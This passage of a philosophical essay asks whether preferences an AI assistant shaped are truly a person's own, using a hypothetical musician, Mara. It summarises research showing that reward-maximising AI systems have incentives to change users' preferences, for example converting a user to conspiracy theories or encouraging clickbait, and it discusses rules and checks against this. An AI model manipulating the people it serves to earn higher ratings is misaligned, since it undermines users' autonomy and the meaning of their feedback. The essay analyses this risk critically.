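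Now suppose 90 out of 100 people with authentic values pass a check, but only 30 out of 100 people with implanted values do. Of the 120 who pass, 90 have authentic values, so passing raises the chance that a person's values are authentic from 50 to 75 per cent. Of the 80 who fail, 10 have authentic values, so failing lowers the chance to about 13 per cent.

Passing a second check of the same quality would raise the chance to 90 per cent if the two checks were independent. But if one habit of reasoning gets the same people with implanted values through both, the second adds no evidence. A yearly review by the assistant therefore can't become strong evidence through repetition.

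These percentages are invented, and finding the real ones would be difficult. Researchers would need a group of people whose values they already knew were implanted, and philosophers disagree about who belongs in that group. They could start with clear cases, such as volunteers whose preferences a hypnotist had changed. The calculation also assumes that each person's values are either authentic or implanted, so the 75 per cent is meaningless if there is no fact about which Mara's are.

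### An assistant that can change its own judge

Carroll and colleagues study what an AI system should do when it can change the person whose approval it seeks. They start from the Markov decision process, a standard model in which a system repeatedly takes an action, the situation changes, and the system receives a reward. The goal is to maximize total reward over some number of steps.

They add the person's "cognitive state", meaning everything about her that affects how she rates an outcome, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system's actions can change this state. Each state has its own reward function, so the same outcome can score well under one state and badly under another. Someone has to choose which state's reward function to use before anyone can say what the system should do.

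Applying this to Mara, suppose that the assistant can talk her into a quiet life, and that she spends the first year of it still judging by her old standards. After that she has the new ones. Over ten years, the totals are:

| Whose standards score each year | Leave her in music | Change her | What the assistant should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial: Mara's at 25 | 100 | 40 | Leave her |
| Current: whichever she has that year | 100 | 112 | Change her |
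| Final: whichever she has at the end | 100 | 120 | Change her |

If each year is scored by the standards she holds at the time, the result depends on how far ahead the assistant plans. Over three years, the total is 30 if the assistant leaves her in music and 28 if it changes her. Over five years, the totals are 50 and 52. Carroll and colleagues prove that, in a simple class of cases, a system that plans far enough ahead will always have an incentive to change a person who would give higher average scores afterward.

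Their example is Bob, whom a system can turn into a conspiracy theorist. Bob scores his first exposure to conspiracy theories at −100 because he doesn't want it. Once he believes them, he scores each further exposure at 100, so a system that plans three steps ahead will convert him. Planning only one step ahead isn't safe either, because it favours clickbait, which pleases people at first but later loses their trust.

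Judging an assistant by a person's final standards gives it even more freedom, because the person's earlier objections don't count. If Bob's final standards are used, a system should convert him even if it plans only one step ahead. Carroll and colleagues think the usual way of training chatbots on human ratings resembles this, since people rate an answer after it has affected them. Training recommendation systems on clicks is closer to using current standards.

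The result of using a person's initial standards depends on which point in their life counts as initial, even though these standards look like the safest choice. An assistant that first learned Mara's standards at 35 would hold her to the quiet life and steer her back if she began to miss music. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in". Initial standards can also make a person miserable. In an example they adapt from Parfit, a man called Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that used his initial standards would push him into poetry and keep him there.

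They compare eight possible choices of judge, including these three, and find that each either permits influence people would object to or forbids nearly all influence. Their own choice, the most cautious, allows the assistant to influence a person only if the result is at least as good as doing nothing by every set of standards she could come to have. Changing Mara fails this test because, by her old standards, it scores 40 and doing nothing scores 100.

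Comparing the scores is also questionable, because it assumes that a 12 by one set of standards and a 10 by another share a common unit. If the quiet life scored only 8 by Mara's new standards, she would still much prefer it to music, which would score 2. But an assistant that used her final standards would leave her in music, since ten years of the quiet life would total 80 instead of 120.

Better measurement wouldn't solve everything. Carroll and colleagues describe Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her couch. An AI trainer could nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want the nudge then, but after exercising she is glad of it and wants more. Many people would nudge Diana and leave Bob alone, but a rule that looks only at the scores can't treat them differently, because their cases have exactly the same mathematical structure.

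Carroll and colleagues concede that the model could be faulted for omitting whatever makes the two cases different, but they doubt that engineers could ever include all of it. The missing factors probably include whether the new beliefs are true and whether the person already wanted to become like this. The philosophical accounts differ on these factors, so the model can't distinguish the cases until it includes an answer drawn from those accounts.

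### Limits instead of a judge

Kanwal and Tran object that the cautious rule would often tell an assistant to do nothing, and they think influence on preferences is natural and unavoidable. They would let an AI system pursue its best estimate of a person's well-being, within five limits:

- **Inner coherence.** The system should not cause lasting conflict between her short-term wants, goals, commitments and values.
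- **Reflective endorsement.** Looking back at the end, she should not wish for some readily available alternative.
- **Bounded influence.** Her preferences should not move too far or too fast from where they would have gone under some baseline.
- **Epistemic integrity.** Factual errors that affect her preferences should not grow.
- **Empowerment under uncertainty.** The less certain the system is about what she wants, the more it should keep her options open.

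Mara's ten years easily meet the second limit, because the test uses her standards at 35. They probably meet the first too, since by then her wants, commitments and values all agree. Whether they meet the fourth is less certain, because even true stories may have left her with a false belief about how most musicians end up. The fifth would have protected her best at 25. An assistant that couldn't tell whether she wanted to escape music or only a bad orchestra should have encouraged her to keep playing while she found out.

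Whether influence is bounded depends on the baseline, which Kanwal and Tran leave open. The assistant moved Mara a long way compared with having no adviser. But Kanwal and Tran suggest that in education the right comparison may be a human tutor. If the baseline is the mentor in version D, who said the same words, the assistant's influence in versions A and B is zero. The choice of baseline therefore largely determines how much influence the assistant is judged to have had.

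Their formula also adds up the distance from the baseline at every step, so a change that lasts uses up more of the allowance than one that fades. A shift of one unit that lasts ten years counts as 10, while a craze that moves someone five units for one year counts as 5. This makes sense if the worry is implanted values, but it would also penalize a good teacher's lasting influence. Kanwal and Tran present their limits as one possible set, and accept that a baseline of no intervention is wrong for someone already caught in addiction or violence.

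### Checks from outside

A check is useful only if people with implanted values often fail it, and widespread use of AI makes it easier for them to pass. If 60 of them passed the earlier check instead of 30, passing it would raise the chance that someone's values are authentic only from 50 to 60 per cent.

The simplest check is to compare current values with a record of earlier ones. Mara's diary from age 25 is one such record, and a dated questionnaire would be more precise. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) used a questionnaire to detect a change after a single conversation. In each of three rounds, 200 American adults wrote advice for someone facing a real dilemma and answered a standard questionnaire about their values. In the second round, three of the four groups first talked with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes. The researchers had instructed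 the AI to help people think without recommending anything, and the instructions named no values. The fourth group read a fixed set of AI-written considerations instead.

Compared with that group, the people who talked with an AI gave more weight to their own interests, especially personal success, relative to their relations with others. The difference was 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations. Their opinions of the AI didn't predict how much they shifted, so asking about those opinions would not have identified who had shifted.

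A record can show Mara that she changed, but not whether the change was her own. She will also judge it by her present standards, and may see only vanity in it. Where AI use is pervasive, people who have talked to assistants since childhood lack even this evidence, because they have no record from before. Others will have written their diaries with an assistant's help.

People can also test their standards by spending time without the assistant. In the experiment by Rahman and colleagues, the difference had shrunk to almost nothing by the third round, when nobody used AI. Brief influence may therefore fade after a short break, but influence that has lasted for years may take much longer to recognise. Sharma and colleagues compare it to the way people gradually "lose themselves" in a relationship and realise it only years later.

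If Mara's preference faded after a year away, that would suggest the assistant had been sustaining it, although a keen runner may also stop running when she moves away from her club. If the preference lasted, it might be hers, or it might have become settled. Tess's new standard outlasted her first course of Prozac by months. A break is also hard to arrange when many other people still use AI. According to *Tailored to you* (2026), more than half of the adults in a British survey use it every day. Mara could cancel her subscription and still hear the assistant's usual arguments from her colleagues.

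Mara could also consult people or systems that her assistant hasn't shaped. They can raise questions that her assistant never did, as the lawyer with no AI system of his own might, and this is useful even if their values are no better than hers. A rival company's assistant is the easiest to find, but in the experiment by Rahman and colleagues all three companies' systems moved people in nearly the same direction. A model trained only on writing from before such assistants existed would avoid their influence but bring back the prejudices of that period. Fewer and fewer people have avoided AI, and some avoid it because they already disliked the kind of life it encourages, so they aren't neutral either.

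The last check is to compare many users. If people who began with very different values drift towards the assistant's leanings, the assistant is probably supplying some of what they now value. If it were only helping each of them work out what they cared about, they would have no reason to end up alike. Convergence is less suspicious when it comes from learning the same facts, as when the patients of good doctors tend to smoke less because they know the risks.

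Researchers would need to look for a shared direction of change as well as growing similarity. Rahman and colleagues found that people moved the same way but did not detect them becoming more alike. For example, two users who score 2 and 8 on ambition might later score 3 and 9. Something has moved them both, but they are as far apart as before. In version B, this check could fail, because each assistant follows its own user's ratings and could push different users in different directions. The check might also suggest that the assistants' common leanings did not cause Mara's change, because the people in the experiment moved towards personal success and she moved away from it. The company's secret tuning in version A would still be a possible cause.

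Pervasive use also removes the comparison group. *Tailored to you* reports an experiment in which several effects grew from session to session by about the same amount in every group, so comparing the groups would not have revealed them. A trial that randomly assigned people to assistants with different leanings could still show whether each group drifts towards its own assistant's leanings, if companies allowed their assistants to differ.

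### Using one standard to test another

People who realise that they lost themselves in a relationship must be judging it by some standard, usually one that their partner left unchanged. Mara's assistant taught her to distrust the wish for applause, but she probably disliked double standards long before she used it, and she still does. She can therefore use the older standard to test the newer one, as Kymlicka's view allows.

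She could ask whether she applies the question about applause to both lives. The assistant has always praised her calm evenings over the past ten years, and that praise is a kind of applause. If a wish for applause counts against music, it should count against the quiet life too. She might then think less of the quiet life, or decide that wanting some applause is no great fault and think better of music. She might still prefer her evenings after either correction, but she would have corrected a standard she got from the assistant by using one that she accepted at 25 and still accepts at 35.

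Such a test is persuasive because neither the younger nor the older Mara can dismiss it as the other's prejudice. The cautious rule of Carroll and colleagues similarly relies on what all of a person's possible standards agree about. In both cases, there may be too little agreement to decide between two ways of life. The assistant could also have changed how Mara understands fairness, for instance by teaching her that praise for resting doesn't count as applause. Her friend could help by asking her to write down the rule before she applies it to either life.

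Disagreement within a person is therefore valuable, and the limit on inner conflict that Kanwal and Tran propose could remove some of it. Mara's distress at the sound of a cello conflicts with her present values. An assistant that tried to reduce conflict might help her get over the distress, and she would lose one of the few reactions that could count as evidence against what she has learned. It would do better to first help her find out what the distress is about.

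Widespread use of AI makes this method harder to apply, but not useless. A child who grew up with an assistant might have learned her ideas about ambition, friendship and fairness from it. But she would also have been bored, hurt and surprised by things that no assistant arranged, and some of what it taught her might not fit those experiences.

### Verdicts on the four versions

These verdicts assume the facts of Mara's story are true. Some accounts answer a slightly different question from whether the preference is hers, as noted in their rows.

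| Account | A: secret tuning | B: unplanned drift | C: she asked for it | D: human mentor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt, Watson and Bratman: endorsement | Hers | Hers | Hers | Hers |
| Christman, 1991: would she have resisted the process? | Probably not hers | Possibly not hers | Probably hers | Probably hers |
| Christman, 2009: would its history alienate her? | Unclear | Unclear | Probably hers | Probably hers |
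| Mele: bypassing | No bypassing, but she lacked important facts | No bypassing, but she lacked important facts | No bypassing | No bypassing |
| Colburn: covert influence | Not hers if knowing about the tuning would have stopped the influence | Not hers if knowing about the ratings would have stopped it | Hers if the assistant hid nothing | Hers if the mentor hid nothing |
| Nussbaum and Khader: flourishing | May be bad for her; leaves open whether it is hers | Same as A | Same as A | Same as A |
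| Wolf: ability to see what is good | She is responsible for it if she can still see what is good about music | Same as A | Same as A | Same as A |
| Oshana: power over her life | She may lack autonomy, because of the company's power | Nearly as doubtful as A | Little better than A | Depends on the mentor's power |
| Westlund: answering for oneself | Autonomous if she answers for it herself | Same as A | Same as A | Same as A |
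| Schechtman: life story | Less fully hers while her story omits the company's motive | Less fully hers while her story omits the ratings | Hers if it fits an accurate story | Hers if it fits an accurate story |
| Brandt: full information | Hers if it would survive full information; there may be no single answer | Same as A | Same as A | Same as A |
| Revisability | Hers if she can still give it up, which the tuning may make harder | Hers if she can still give it up | Hers if she can still give it up | Hers if she can still give it up |
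| Incompatibilists about autonomy | Not hers if causes beyond her control fixed it, but then neither was her ambition at 25 | Same as A | Same as A | Same as A |
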